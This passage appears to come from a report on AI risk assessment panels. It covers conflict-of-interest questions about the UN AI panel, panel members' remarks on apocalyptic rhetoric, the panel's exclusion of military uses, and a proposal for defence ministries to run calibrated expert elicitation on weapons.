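In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". That word could refer to interests that members had declared and the UN had managed, or to interests that the UN had missed. Publishing the declarations would show which. A tie to a developer's funder is also weaker than a job at the developer, and donors who invested in AI companies may include people worried about AI as well as people hoping to profit from it.

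Members' public statements are not a reliable sign of bias either. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* quotes Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, as saying that "investing in fear is not that helpful". A sceptic could call this the company's view, but two people who don't work for technology companies made similar remarks. Maria Ressa, a journalist who co-chairs the panel, criticised apocalyptic talk at the same event, and Bengio called for a rational discussion instead of shouting.

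### Which military questions the panels cover

The General Assembly limited the UN panel to the "non-military domain", so the panel leaves out military applications, lethal autonomous weapons, and the misuse of chemical and biological technology where it concerns the military. It does consider attacks by non-state actors. It says studies show that AI is lowering the expertise such attackers need, but that the extent of the danger remains poorly understood. Its brief on the Hugging Face attack shows that it can also examine a cyber incident when no armed force is involved.

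| Panel | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical attacks | Use by armed forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRI's 2025 biorisk study | No | Human-caused epidemics | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Yes | Yes | No chapter on it |
| UN panel | Outside the military domain | By non-state actors | Excluded by its mandate |

A minister who cites the UN panel or the International AI Safety Report in a debate about autonomous weapons is citing experts who did not assess those weapons. The exclusion is understandable, since states would probably not have agreed to a panel that examined their weapons. But it leaves the most widely representative group of experts with no assessment of battlefield use, and the people who do assess it mostly work for armed forces, their suppliers or their critics.

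A defence ministry or legislature could fill some of this gap by running its own expert elicitation. Cooke's method would suit this task, because past weapons tests provide calibration questions with known answers. Experts could first estimate how often a system failed in a past trial whose results they had not seen, and then estimate how a new system would perform. An office that does not want to buy the new system should choose the experts and write the questions. The suppliers' engineers could explain the technology and then leave.
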